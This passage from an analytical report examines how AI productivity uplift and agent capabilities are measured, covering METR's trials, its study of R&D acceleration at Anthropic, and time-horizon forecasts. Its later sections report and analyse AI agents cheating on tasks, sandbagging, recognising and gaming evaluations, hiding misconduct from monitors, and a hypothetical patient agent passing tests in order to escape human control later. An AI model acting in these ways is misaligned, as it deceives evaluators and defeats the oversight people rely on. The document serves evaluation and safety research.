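Output can also rise by more than the task times suggest, for example if she builds useful things she would never have attempted by hand. Some effects appear only later. A tool she writes in March may save her an hour on every job until December, or she may lose two days in August to code she never properly understood. A study that measures only the time until she delivers the page misses both effects.

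### METR's randomised trial

In July 2025, Joel Becker and colleagues at METR published a randomised controlled trial, the most reliable way to separate the effect of AI from other differences between tasks (abstract reproduced in Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding*). Sixteen developers completed 246 tasks in mature open-source projects, on which they had an average of five years' experience. The researchers randomly assigned each task to allow or forbid the use of AI. When AI was allowed, the developers mostly used the code editor Cursor Pro with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

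With AI, the tasks took 19% longer. The developers had expected AI to shorten them by 24%, and after finishing they still believed it had shortened them by 20%. Outside experts were even further off. This is what the percentages mean for a task that takes an hour without AI:

| | Time with AI |
|---|---|
| Forecast by economists | 37 minutes |
| Forecast by machine-learning experts | 37 minutes |
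| Forecast by the developers | 46 minutes |
| Developers' belief afterwards | 48 minutes |
| Measured | 71 minutes |

Becker and colleagues examined 20 features of the setting that might have caused the slowdown, including the projects' size and quality standards and the developers' experience with AI. They couldn't completely rule out that the experiment itself affected the result, but the slowdown persisted across their analyses.

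The slowdown is a poor guide to 2026 because agents have improved greatly. It was also specific to people who knew their code very well and so had less to gain from help. Developers' misjudgment of their own speed may have outlasted the slowdown. They thought they had worked 1.25 times as fast with AI on tasks they had just finished, but they had worked 0.84 times as fast, so they overestimated their speed by about half.

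The trial measured hours per task, not output over months. Each developer did about 15 tasks, some with AI and some without. If code written with AI in March made a task in May harder, and the May task was randomly assigned to be done without AI, the extra time would have counted against working without AI, even though using AI had caused it.

### Why the follow-up was hard to read

METR then began a larger trial. METR's *Progress Report* (2025), which covers September to November, describes about 40 developers and around 300 tasks. By February 2026 METR had new data, but the data were unreliable because some developers had avoided certain tasks, or the study altogether, rather than risk having to work without AI.

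Suppose a developer has ten jobs that would each take two hours by hand. An agent would halve the time for four of them and make no difference to the other six, so it would save her four hours out of 20, or 20%. If she keeps those four jobs out of the trial because she doesn't want to do them by hand, the trial will show no saving. Random assignment still makes the comparison fair, but only for the six jobs where AI doesn't help.

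Developers who use agents for nearly everything may refuse to take part, and they probably have the most to gain. Refusing to take part and withholding jobs both make AI look less useful than it is. Recruiting more developers doesn't solve the problem, and METR can't easily correct for it because it has no times for the missing jobs.

Developers had also started to run several agents at once, which makes it unclear how long a task takes. Suppose three agents work simultaneously for an hour on jobs that would each have taken the developer an hour and a half. Timed separately, each job went 1.5 times as fast, but she got four and a half hours of work done in one hour.

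Randomising whole months instead of single tasks would deal with parallel work and capture some delayed effects. But participants would have to give up AI for a month at a time, and even fewer people would agree to that. Finding people willing to be in the control group also gets harder as agents improve.

### Counting code and asking people

Records of ordinary work avoid the recruitment problem. They are plentiful and cheap, and they cover many kinds of task, as METR (2026) noted in May, but they are usually subject to selection effects and are often hard to interpret.

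Anthropic reported that in the second quarter of 2026 its contributors merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026) examined what this implies about a researcher's total output. Coding is only part of research, so total output need not have risen eightfold. But he argues that the uplift from coding agents is above 2 under all the standard economic models he considered, if each line of code is as good and as concise as it was before 2025.

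A model that economists often use, the Cobb–Douglas function, shows how such a number can arise:

*R* = *C*^*a* × *N*^(1 − *a*)

- *R* is research output.
- *C* is the amount of code.
- *N* is everything else, such as reading, thinking and meetings.
- *a* is the share of working time that goes into coding.

In this model, researchers who become eight times as productive at coding still spend the same share of their time on it. They produce eight times as much code, and their research output rises by a factor of 8^*a*.

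| Share of time spent coding | Uplift if all the code is as useful as before | Uplift if half of it is worthless |
|---|---|---|
| One half | 2.8 | 2.0 |
| One third | 2.0 | 1.6 |
| One fifth | 1.5 | 1.3 |

The result depends on how well extra code can substitute for other work. In the comments on Kwa's post, one reader says they can test more product ideas but find good ones about as often as before. Another supposes that every project needs code and other work in fixed proportions, and that coding and other work each used to take half the time. Even if coding took no time, output and the amount of useful code could then at most double. An eightfold increase in code would therefore mean that the proportions aren't fixed, that coding used to take much more than half the time, or that most of the additional code wasn't needed.

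Kwa says that the assumptions and conclusion are his own and that others at METR disagree. Claude checked the mathematics, but no second person did. Maintainers rejected about half the agent-written code that passed its tests, which is another reason to be careful with a count of lines, although Anthropic's figure covers only code that the company accepted.

Surveys give estimates of a similar size. On its *Featured Research* page, METR summarises a survey of 349 technical workers, who reported that AI had multiplied the value of their work by a median of 1.4 to 2. METR doubts the magnitude because people struggle to answer complex quantitative questions accurately. If these workers overestimated as much as the developers in the 2025 trial, the true multiplier would be about 0.9 to 1.3, a range that includes no gain at all. This correction is crude, because the trial measured speed with much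 older tools and the survey asked about value.

Claims about productivity can also mean several things. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* proposes a strict reading of a fourfold gain, in which Anthropic would have to be indifferent between its present situation and having no AI but technical staff who did everything four times as fast, including meetings and thinking. The post considers it very unlikely that Anthropic's models were that useful. In its May review of an Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) found that the company's staff survey provided little evidence about the overall level of risk, partly because of the sample, the wording, and METR's own experience that such answers are badly calibrated.

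METR's *Notes* includes two other approaches. Amy Deng used 5,305 records of METR staff working with Claude Code to look for an upper limit on the time agents save. Such records tend to exaggerate the saving, because people give agents jobs they would otherwise have skipped. An agent that makes a chart that would have taken a person three hours saves that time only if someone would have made the chart anyway. Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush looked at whether public discoveries in cybersecurity, mathematics and algorithms were arriving faster. Discoveries are much closer to the goal of research than lines of code are, but their number also depends on how many people are looking and what they choose to publish.

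### METR's study inside Anthropic

For an AI company, the most important output of research is better models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined whether Anthropic was producing them faster, and how much of any increase in speed was due to AI. METR's staff worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the work took the equivalent of two and a half full-time people and included about 15 interviews. METR's staff also saw data on benchmark scores, computing power, headcount and staff's use of AI. METR took no payment but received free tokens.

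METR measured progress with Anthropic's version of the benchmark-based Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, the index has risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Anthropic made about as much progress in a year as it had in the previous two. Overall, METR judges that the company is improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

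The estimate depends partly on models that nobody outside the company can use. The Indian Express describes three of them, whose training finished between July and October. Anthropic's system card for Haiku 5.5 had given a figure of 1.7. METR's figure is higher because it includes newer, unreleased models, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger thezvi accepts that, judging by the public models alone, Mythos could have been a single step up, with the rate of progress otherwise unchanged.

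Rodriguez reports a related argument by Toby Ord in *AI is now building AI twice as fast*. Mythos came from a much larger training run, and runs like that usually bring a one-off jump. Suppose the index used to rise 10 points a year and rose 19 in the past year. If 5 of those points came from the jump, the underlying rate is 14 points a year, or 1.4 times the old one. Ord's estimate is also about 1.4, but METR never published the breakdown needed to determine the size of the jump.

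| Basis of the estimate | Rate compared with before |
|---|---|
| METR's main analysis | 1.9 |
| METR's alternative analyses | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Anthropic's system card for Haiku 5.5 | 1.7 |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 |
| Ord's allowance for a larger training run | About 1.4 |

METR gives two possible explanations for the lower figure for all developers. The data may understate how fast Anthropic progressed earlier, which would exaggerate the later increase, or Anthropic's models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models.

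The choice of benchmarks also affects how fast an index rises. Before METR's study, Todd guessed in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that Anthropic's index contains more coding and agent tasks than Epoch AI's, which depends more on mathematics at the top of the scale. An index weighted towards coding will rise faster if models improve most at coding. But scores can lag behind achievements. Rodriguez notes that models' mathematics scores have not begun to rise much faster, even though AI has begun to solve problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades.

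### Inferring a cause without a control group

No comparable laboratory stopped using AI in October 2025, so METR had little to compare Anthropic with except Anthropic's own past. METR looked for explanations that the data could rule out. It is confident that faster growth in training compute, the processing power used to train models, did not cause the acceleration. According to Rodriguez, a hiring spree, a large amount of new data or a research breakthrough might have started the acceleration but can't explain why it has lasted.

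The speed-up began around the time Claude became able to write code alone for hours, which is consistent with AI being a cause. Several researchers also told METR in interviews that AI had sped up work in their area a lot. One said colleagues had found very promising directions only because they could give Claude ten ideas and see which worked. METR's best guess is that about 80% of the current acceleration comes from AI.

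If Anthropic's rate of progress has doubled, that guess means AI adds 0.8 times the old rate and other causes add 0.2. Without AI, the company would be improving its models 1.2 times as fast as before. If the company is really improving them only 1.3 times as fast, AI adds 0.24 times the old rate. This arithmetic treats the causes as separate, but they probably reinforce one another. For example, an agent that proposes experiments is more useful to a laboratory with enough computing power to run them.

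METR also thinks causes other than AI probably contributed a lot to the acceleration when it began in late 2025. That weakens the argument from timing, which is that the acceleration began when Claude got better at coding. The case for AI then depends more on what happened during 2026, and Anthropic redacted much of the evidence about that.

**Staff estimates add little.** In informal polls on Slack, employees with access to the most capable internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive on average, double what they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. Infobae reports that METR treated this as very weak evidence, since people answered with little effort and one person's productivity gain is not the same as the company's. The estimate is at least compatible with a doubling of progress, because 12 times the labour would double progress if it depended on labour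 and computing power as in the Cobb–Douglas function above, with an exponent of 0.28 for labour. But many other pairs of numbers would fit equally well.

Anthropic's progress may have accelerated because the company put more into its research. METR thought in advance that a marked acceleration would be surprising, because returns to research diminish and progress depends on growing compute, so some other input would probably have had to increase a great deal. That input could be AI labour, but it could also be spending on data or experiments. Ord points out that ruling out *faster* growth in training compute does not rule out a single unusually large training run.

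The effects of AI and spending on progress are hard to separate even in principle, because agents cost money to run. If Anthropic doubled its budget for agents and made faster progress, one analyst could attribute the result to AI and another to spending, and both would be right. To separate the two effects, METR would need to know what Anthropic would have achieved by spending the same money on more staff or experiments. The difference matters for forecasts because a company can't keep doubling its budget for long, whereas agents that improve the next generation of agents might keep the acceleration going.

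New training methods can also steepen the trend. Epoch AI found that, on three of its four measures, reasoning models started with a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as other models. Several changes arrived within the same few months, including heavier use of reinforcement learning and more computing power for each answer, so Epoch AI could date the acceleration but couldn't attribute it to any one change. METR had a similar task inside Anthropic.

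Staff told METR that AI sped up research mainly by assisting people, with some signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon matter more. So even if METR is right about the 80%, the result is weak evidence about whether agents can plan over months, because researchers can double their pace with agents that are good at jobs lasting an afternoon.

### What outsiders can check

METR submitted a report of about 100 pages. Anthropic had the right to redact anything that wasn't public, and removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish accepts that this makes METR's work harder to check, in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He argues that disclosing exactly what drives the speed-up would show other developers how to go faster and would reveal commercial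 secrets.

Despite the redactions, outsiders can partly test the acceleration with public benchmark data. Rodriguez describes how the economist Karthik Tadepalli tried this, expecting to cast doubt on METR's result, but ended up convinced. Outsiders have no comparable way to test the 80%. They also can't examine why METR saw no major bottleneck in the next 12 months, because Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, according to thezvi. METR isn't confident in that finding, having changed its view several times as it received more data.

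The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris replies to Ord that benchmark scores were only the part of METR's evidence that Anthropic let it publish, not the main reason for its conclusion. He may well be right, but if so, readers have to trust METR's reading of evidence that METR itself says had several plausible interpretations. AP also reports some disagreement within METR's team. According to thezvi, the team had not expected a substantial acceleration, which counts slightly in METR's favour.

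The difference between 1.7 and 2 matters to Anthropic because its safety policy sets a threshold at the point where AI speeds up research enough to make two years of progress in one. In August the company said that progress had accelerated "by less than a factor of 2". Rodriguez reports that METR got 1.97 from Anthropic's private numbers. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR considers it plausible that the models of mid-July had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. The estimate from benchmark data has a confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8, so it can't show by itself whether Anthropic was above or below 2. The company has since declared in a filing for its stock-market listing that it has crossed the threshold, based on its current pace and what it expects from its next models.

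## When the system exploits or recognises the test

An agent can score highly without doing the task, or recognise a test and behave differently from how it would in real use. Cheating became a serious problem for METR's time-horizon estimates in June 2026, when METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and got results that differed by a factor of more than 20.

### Three time horizons for one model

METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods that the task forbids. It detected more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had run on the same scaffold. Sol's time horizon depended on how METR scored the runs in which it detected cheating.

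| Cheating counts as | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Nothing (METR discards the run) | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Success | Over 270 hours | Not reported |

Suppose an agent makes 20 runs at 16-hour tasks. It passes eight honestly, fails six honestly and cheats in the other six. Its success rate is 40% if cheating counts as failure, 57% if evaluators discard the six runs, and 70% if cheating counts as success. What they would like to know is how often the agent would pass if it never cheated:

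*p* = *s* + *c* × *r*

- *s* is the share of runs it passed honestly, here 0.4.
- *c* is the share in which it cheated, here 0.3.
- *r* is the chance that it would have passed those runs by honest work.

Let *r* be the share of cheating runs that the agent would have passed without cheating. Nobody knows *r*, because the agent cheated in those runs instead of finishing the work. Counting them as failures assumes *r* is 0, and counting them as successes assumes it is 1. Discarding them assumes *r* equals the pass rate in the honest runs, which is 8 out of 14.

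Each rule is reasonable for a different question. A shop owner who needs correct accounts gains nothing from accounts that only get past a check. If cheating counts as failure, the score roughly measures how much honest work she would get if she left the agent alone. The score may understate the agent's ability, since an agent that could have solved the task but took a shortcut gets a zero. It can also overstate that ability, because any cheating the evaluators miss counts as success.

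If cheating counts as success, the score measures how often the agent can pass by any means, which might interest someone worried about hacking. But a shortcut through a 16-hour task might take ten minutes, so the 270-hour figure doesn't mean that Sol can replace 270 hours of human labour.

Discarding the runs in which an agent cheats works only if it cheats about equally often on tasks it could solve and tasks it couldn't. If it cheats mainly when it is stuck, the remaining runs make it look more capable than it is. In Sol's case, discarding these runs also left METR with no data for several of its most informative long tasks, so the interval stretches from less than two working days to more than five working years.

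METR usually counts cheating as failure. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* points out that this rule puts Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos. The ranking partly reflects how much each model cheats, since two equally able models would get different horizons if one cheated more.

METR considers none of the three time-horizon figures robust, so it relied instead on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had shared. It concluded from these that Sol was not significantly beyond the best existing models and could not fully automate AI research. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) also places the model below the company's "High" threshold for AI self-improvement. These conclusions may well be right, but the time horizon contributed little to them.

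The only way to learn about *r* is to collect new data. Evaluators can repair the tasks and rerun them, if the testing window allows, or tell the agent more firmly not to cheat. METR believes that the wording of prompts and tasks can affect how often a model cheats. A score obtained with a firm warning shows how the agent behaves when warned, which is useful to an owner who plans to give the same warning.

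Evaluators can't correct for cheating by lowering every model's score by the same amount either. The nonprofit Center for AI Safety built CheatBench to measure cheating, and IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* reports cheating probabilities of 78% for Grok, 75% for Gemini and DeepSeek, 39% for Muse Spark 1.3 and 11% for Claude Opus 5.5. The article connects cheating to reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable results, which rewards a model for passing regardless of how it passed. Long tasks probably make the problem worse, because a shortcut saves more work and the agent has more time to find one.

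### Why a patient agent would pass

Sol's cheating was at least visible. Cohen, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Regulating advanced artificial agents*, describe a kind of agent whose misconduct evaluators would probably never see. Their article in *Science*, whose authors include Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, concerns long-term planning agents. The Center for AI Policy, which interviewed the lead author, Michael Cohen, gives the article's definition: algorithms designed to produce plans and to prefer whichever plan they expect to serve a given goal better over a long time. The argument runs roughly as follows:

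1. An agent that plans far ahead to maximise its reward has a reason to take control away from people, because they might withhold the reward. Agents with other long-term goals have a similar reason, because people might interfere.
2. A sufficiently capable agent would understand this. If it recognised a test, it would also understand that its developers would deploy it only if it passed.
3. It would therefore behave well in the test, just as a safe agent would, and evaluators could not tell the two apart.
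4. Evaluators could learn more by giving the agent a real opportunity to escape human control, but then it might succeed.

Cohen told the Center for AI Policy that a convincing imitation of such an opportunity would avoid the dilemma only until an agent saw through it. He argued that researchers could publish years of successful results on weaker agents, and those results would be irrelevant to the first agent that recognised the imitation.

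Patience makes the problem worse. Suppose an agent values a successful escape at 100 and gets nothing if it tries during a test. If waiting for a surer opportunity reduces that value by 1, waiting is worth 99, so the agent should act now only if it is more than 99% certain that the opportunity is real. An agent that cares only about this week gains nothing by waiting, so it should act if there is any chance of success. Evaluators therefore have to make a patient agent almost certain that the opportunity is real, because even slight doubt gives it a reason to behave well.

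The more often an unsafe agent recognises the test, the weaker a pass is as evidence of safety. Suppose a safe agent always passes, while an unsafe one always passes when it recognises the test and passes 10% of the time when it doesn't.

| Chance that an unsafe agent recognises the test | How much a pass multiplies the odds that the agent is safe |
|---|---|
| 0% | 10 |
| 50% | 1.8 |
| 90% | 1.1 |
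| 100% | 1 (no information) |

Passing further tests adds little evidence of safety if the agent recognises them all by the same signs. But in this example a single failure proves that the agent is unsafe, however good it is at recognising tests. Evaluators can therefore keep using behavioural tests to identify dangerous agents long after a pass has stopped showing that an agent is safe.

Cohen and colleagues conclude that developers should not be permitted to build sufficiently capable long-term planning agents, and that governments should strictly control the resources needed to build them. Because they don't trust tests to identify dangerous systems, they need another criterion. Osogami (2025) notes in *AI Agents Should be Regulated* that the only specific one the *Science* article suggests is the amount of computing power used in training. In the Center for AI Policy interview, Cohen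 accepted that such a rule would also stop some harmless systems. He would exempt systems that purely imitate people, and would relax the rule once researchers knew how to verify that an agent was safe.

Osogami objects that training compute fails to capture agents that get much of their ability from reasoning while they work. He proposes limiting how many consecutive actions an agent may take without human involvement, and raising the limit only after shorter sequences have been shown to carry very low risk. That rule would depend on agents' past behaviour, so an agent could behave safely under each limit and wait to cause harm until it is allowed a longer sequence.

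### What the agent needs

Evaluation awareness, the ability to distinguish a test from real use, would help an agent carry out this strategy but isn't required. Osogami points out that an agent could behave harmlessly until a set date by which its developers will have deployed it. An agent could also misbehave only when it was almost certain to succeed. Evaluators can't safely offer it such an opportunity, so it would pass every responsible test without knowing which situations were tests.

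The strategy requires a goal that extends beyond the test. An agent that behaves well in May to get something it wants in December must still want it in December. The goal could persist across separate runs because copies of a model share the same weights, the numbers set by training. The copy in the test and the copy in deployment could therefore have the same goal without either remembering the other. This makes the goal drift that Arike and colleagues found within long runs weaker evidence against the argument than it first appears. However, further training between the test and deployment could change the goal.

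A pass can mislead evaluators even if the agent has no long-term goal. *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes between strategic and incidental dependence on signs of a test. In strategic dependence, the agent uses these signs to pursue different objectives in different settings, while in incidental dependence it has merely learned habits that fit tests. A model trained on many tidy exercises might handle a tidy test well and a messy shop badly, without any intention to deceive. Its behaviour within the test can't show which kind of dependence it has. Either kind makes the agent unreliable for the shop owner, but the difference matters a lot to a regulator because a model with poor habits isn't looking for a chance to escape control.

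### How well models recognise tests

Models can often recognise a test when asked to. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) collected 413 records of tests and 333 of real use, showed them to 12 models, and asked questions such as whether the interaction served a practical task or measured the model's performance. They calculated how often each model rated a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real interaction. Guessing would score 0.5 and perfect recognition 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model scored highest in each of the three closed-source families.

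When Li and colleagues showed six models real coding sessions, the models wrongly classified them as tests about half the time. But on some of the benchmarks, three of the newest models correctly identified a test more than 83% of the time. An agent that treated half of its real work as a possible test would pass up many opportunities to misbehave, but a patient agent could wait for later ones.

If an unsafe agent recognised 83% of tests unprompted, and behaved well whenever it did, a pass would multiply the odds that an agent is safe by only about 1.2. But Li and colleagues treat their scores as an upper limit on what models recognise unprompted, because a model that can't identify a test when asked is unlikely to recognise one unprompted. That limit holds only if models answer honestly, which nobody has tested. An agent hiding its intentions would also have reason to hide that it recognises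 tests, so this measurement is least reliable for the agents Cohen worries about.

The questions also affect the result. Li and colleagues found that using one fixed set for every model could lower a score by up to 0.08, more than many of the differences between models. The model that had produced the real interactions was another source of error, because every judge found one Claude model's sessions the least test-like.

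Evaluators can instead read a model's reasoning for mentions of a test. According to Li and colleagues, Apollo Research found such mentions in up to a third of some runs by Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and Anthropic saw them rise from 20% to 80% while training Claude Sonnet 4.5. These figures are lower limits, since a model can recognise a test without writing that down. Models that don't reason before answering mention tests less than 1% of the time, but their behaviour doesn't clearly suggest that they are unaware of being tested.

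### Whether recognition changes behaviour

An agent that recognises a test may not change its behaviour. In the UK AI Security Institute's *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) placed four models in a simulated AI laboratory to see whether they would sabotage safety research. They analysed separately whether the models could distinguish tests from real use and whether they tended to do so.

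Experiments show that models can behave differently when they recognise a test. In *Value Leakage (2026)*, researchers studied whether models' own values quietly bias their answers. When the researchers added a note saying the prompt was part of an evaluation, the models mentioned the test more often and the bias fell sharply. Without the note, most models showed little or no clear awareness of a test, so the researchers doubt that hidden awareness explains the bias they originally measured. An evaluator who had used only prompts with the note would have greatly underestimated the models' normal bias.

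Other researchers have altered the internal signals that accompany awareness of a test, and Li and colleagues report that this changes behaviour relevant to safety. The method partly answers Cohen's argument. If the agent starts to misbehave when evaluators suppress those signals, they have found behaviour that ordinary testing would have missed. If nothing changes, the agent may be safe, or the evaluators may have suppressed the wrong signals. The method also needs access to a model's internals, which outside evaluators of closed models rarely have.

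Recognising a test can also make a model behave worse if it treats its actions in a simulation as having no consequences, as the vending agent did when it considered skipping a refund. Or it may *sandbag*, which means deliberately scoring below its ability. A low score could then mean either that the agent can't plan over months or that it is sandbagging.

To manipulate a result reliably, an agent also has to work out what the test measures. Forkast, a news site, describes one of Apollo Research's sandbagging tests in which GPT-5.6 Sol tried to game the evaluation. In about 70% of the samples where it tried this, Sol was completely wrong about which behaviour the test was measuring, and so chose an ineffective strategy. That suggests Sol couldn't yet do what premise 3 requires very consistently. The scores can still be inaccurate, because even a mistaken attempt to please the evaluators changes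 the agent's behaviour.

The evidence on lasting goals is less direct. Only three of the 12 models that He and colleagues tested consistently finished a simulated year with more money than they started with. This suggests that most of those models would struggle with a patient strategy that needed constant attention. But a model that fails at running a company could still behave well until a good opportunity arises, because that takes much less skill.

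Training may be moving models towards the kind of agent Cohen described. In 2024 he told the Center for AI Policy that language models were technically reinforcement learners but weak ones, and that their strength came from imitating human text. Developers have since used reinforcement learning much more heavily. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents pose Catastrophic Risks*, warned that frontier systems were rapidly developing abilities in deception and long-term planning. However, reinforcement learning on hour-long tasks rewards success within the hour. The argument depends heavily on whether it also produces goals that last for months, which is a separate question.

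### When misconduct disappears

Current models often misbehave openly, which is probably the best reason to think that tests still work. An agent following the strategy in Cohen's argument would not have cheated so openly on METR's tasks. IT Brew describes security incidents in which agents hacked or otherwise misbehaved while pursuing their evaluation objectives. These incidents support the fourth premise, that realistic tests can be dangerous, and suggest that a test can do harm even if nobody designed it to tempt the agent. But they also show that many agents sometimes misbehave even when evaluators are watching.

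METR found Sol's overt misconduct somewhat reassuring, because if OpenAI could detect cheating and attempts to conceal misbehaviour, it would probably also detect worse tendencies, such as systematic power-seeking. METR credits OpenAI for monitoring the model's use inside the company, sharing incidents, and not training against the model's written reasoning, since such training could teach it to hide its intentions.

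How far this reassurance extends is debatable. Evaluators can count only the misconduct they detect, so they may catch many incidents without knowing how many they missed. The incidents they catch may also have different causes from the misconduct they worry about. If a model cheats openly because training rewarded passing tests, evaluators learn little about how it would hide a plan that depended on secrecy.

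METR warns that it could become more concerned if future models showed much less misconduct, because they might have learned to evade detection. Suppose evaluators find 90 incidents with one model and nine with its successor. If they catch 90% of incidents with both models, the true number has fallen from 100 to ten. But if the successor hides its misconduct better and they catch only 9% of its incidents, the true number is still 100. Similarly, the simplest explanation for Claude Opus 5.5's low score on CheatBench is that the model cheats less, but the score alone can't rule out that its cheating is harder to detect.

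Evaluators could estimate what share of misconduct they catch by planting known examples in the records and counting how many their monitors find. This would work for familiar kinds of misconduct, though a capable agent might invent others. Evaluators would also need to know how the developer trained the model, since penalising every visible sign of cheating may have taught it to hide the signs. METR says ordinary testing before release can't establish whether models are only getting better at evading the monitors, because that would take deep access to the developer's internal systems.

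## Estimating long-run outcomes without waiting for them

Evaluators who can't run a year-long test can still try to estimate its result. They can extend a trend, estimate the difficulty of long tasks indirectly, predict late outcomes from early ones, or keep monitoring the agent after its release.

| Method | What goes in | What comes out | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trend extrapolation | Past time horizons and release dates | A date for a longer horizon | Growth continues at a known rate |
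| Indirect difficulty estimates | Partial results, AI judgements or benchmark scores | A success rate or horizon for tasks nobody has timed | Patterns found on short tasks hold for long ones |
| Surrogates | Early results, and old records of early and late results | An effect on a late outcome | The early results capture everything that matters later |
| Continued observation | Usage logs, incident reports and access to a company | A record of what happened | Observers notice problems, and early users resemble later ones |

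### Extending the trend

If an agent's time horizon is *h*₀ today and doubles every *d* months, the horizon after *t* months is

*h*(*t*) = *h*₀ × 2^(*t*/*d*)

The forecast depends heavily on *d*, the doubling time, and METR's estimates of it have varied.

| Published | Source | Years covered | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Kwa and colleagues | 2019–2025 | 7 months | 3.3 times |
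| July 2025 | METR | 2024 | Possibly 4 months | 8 times |
| January 2026 | Kwa, of METR | Long-run trend | 6–7 months | 3.3–4 times |
| January 2026 | METR, enlarged suite | Since 2023 | 131 days | 7 times |
| January 2026 | METR, enlarged suite | Since 2024 | 89 days | 17 times |
| November 2026 | Kinniment and colleagues, as Faisal reported | Recent models | 3.6 months | 10 times |

Much of the variation comes from the choice of years. Measurement errors have little effect on a trend that starts in 2019, because horizons have since grown by several orders of magnitude. Kwa notes that it hardly matters whether GPT-2's horizon was half a second or three seconds. But such a trend is also slow to reflect a change in pace. A trend that starts in 2024 reflects a change sooner, but a few noisy measurements can shift it substantially. METR published the two enlarged-suite figures before its March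 correction, which lowered recent horizons.

In April 2026 Lee could not tell whether the recent acceleration was real or a statistical artefact, because Claude Opus 4.6's horizon could have been anywhere from 5 to 66 hours. The November figure makes an artefact less likely, but it doesn't fully confirm the acceleration, because METR had added longer tasks by then and had found in January that the trend depended somewhat on which tasks were in the suite.

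Enough time has passed to check the original forecast. Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025 with a horizon of 59 minutes. The next table projects forward from that point using both the seven-month doubling time from the March 2025 paper and the four-month doubling time that METR thought possible for 2024.

| Model and release date | Seven-month doubling | Four-month doubling | Reported horizon |
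|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, August 2025 | 1 h 47 min | 2 h 47 min | 2 h 17 min |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | 2 h 24 min | 4 h 41 min | 4 h 49 min |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 3 h 14 min | 7 h 52 min | About 12 h |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | 6 h 27 min | 26 h | About 40 h |

The seven-month trend was too slow every time, and by February 2026 its prediction was below METR's confidence interval. The four-month trend did much better, though it was also too low for the two latest models. The last row is the least certain, because it relies on press accounts of METR's newer tasks and because people estimated the lengths of many long tasks without timing anyone.

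Kwa and colleagues also extended their trend to a horizon of one working month, or 167 hours, and forecast that AI systems would reach it between mid-2028 and mid-2031. That forecast now looks too late. A horizon of 40 hours in November 2026 would grow to a working month by the summer of 2027 at the current pace, or by early 2028 even if the doubling time immediately returned to seven months.

Allowing for faster growth did not always make forecasts more accurate. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, written by a METR staff member in early 2026, gave a median forecast of 24 hours for the end of the year, with a 20% chance of more than about 40. The old trend implied slightly less than 20 hours. The outcome was near the top of the staff member's range. By contrast, according to Naam in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the original AI 2027 scenario, a 2025 forecast of very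 rapid progress, had agents completing coding tasks of several months by now. METR's tests don't come close to that.

AI 2027 overshot partly because it assumed that each doubling would take less time than the one before. There is a reasonable argument for this. Kwa points out that an AI system able to do anything a person can would have an infinite horizon, and steady doubling never reaches infinity. Shrinking doubling times can. If the next doubling takes 3.6 months and each one after it takes 90% as long as the last, all the doublings together take

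3.6 / (1 − 0.9) = 36 months

At 95% they take 72 months, and at 100% they never end. A few noisy measurements can't reliably distinguish these cases. Kwa says that changing this one parameter in the AI 2027 team's current forecasting model moves the predicted arrival of a fully automated coder from 2028 to 2050.

*How to game the METR plot* raises a more basic objection, that the straight line on METR's chart follows almost automatically from the method. METR fits a logistic curve, so solving one more task lengthens a model's horizon by a certain percentage, and METR mostly adds models that it expects to advance the frontier. The post is right that the fit turns modest gains in accuracy into multiples of time. But the fit doesn't use release dates, so it can't by itself determine whether the horizon doubles every seven months or every 20.

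Extrapolation has therefore predicted results on tasks like METR's fairly well, provided the forecaster picked the right recent pace. Predicting what those results mean for the world is harder. *The “Length” of “Horizons”*, which doubts that the trend will hold, reports METR's suggestion that substantially automating AI research may require a horizon of tens of hours. The best agents have now reached that horizon. Yet OpenAI's staff still decide what to research, and its agents fail at more than half of tasks that would take a person two to four hours. METR could still be right, because it said only that automation may require such a horizon, not that reaching it would be enough.

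### What a horizon of months would mean

Forecasting a one-month horizon also requires a clear account of what an agent with that horizon could do. METR's suite provides one for short, self-contained tasks, but few jobs that take months are self-contained. Evaluators therefore have to choose which long jobs to count, and Kwa warns that different reasonable choices could produce quite different trends.

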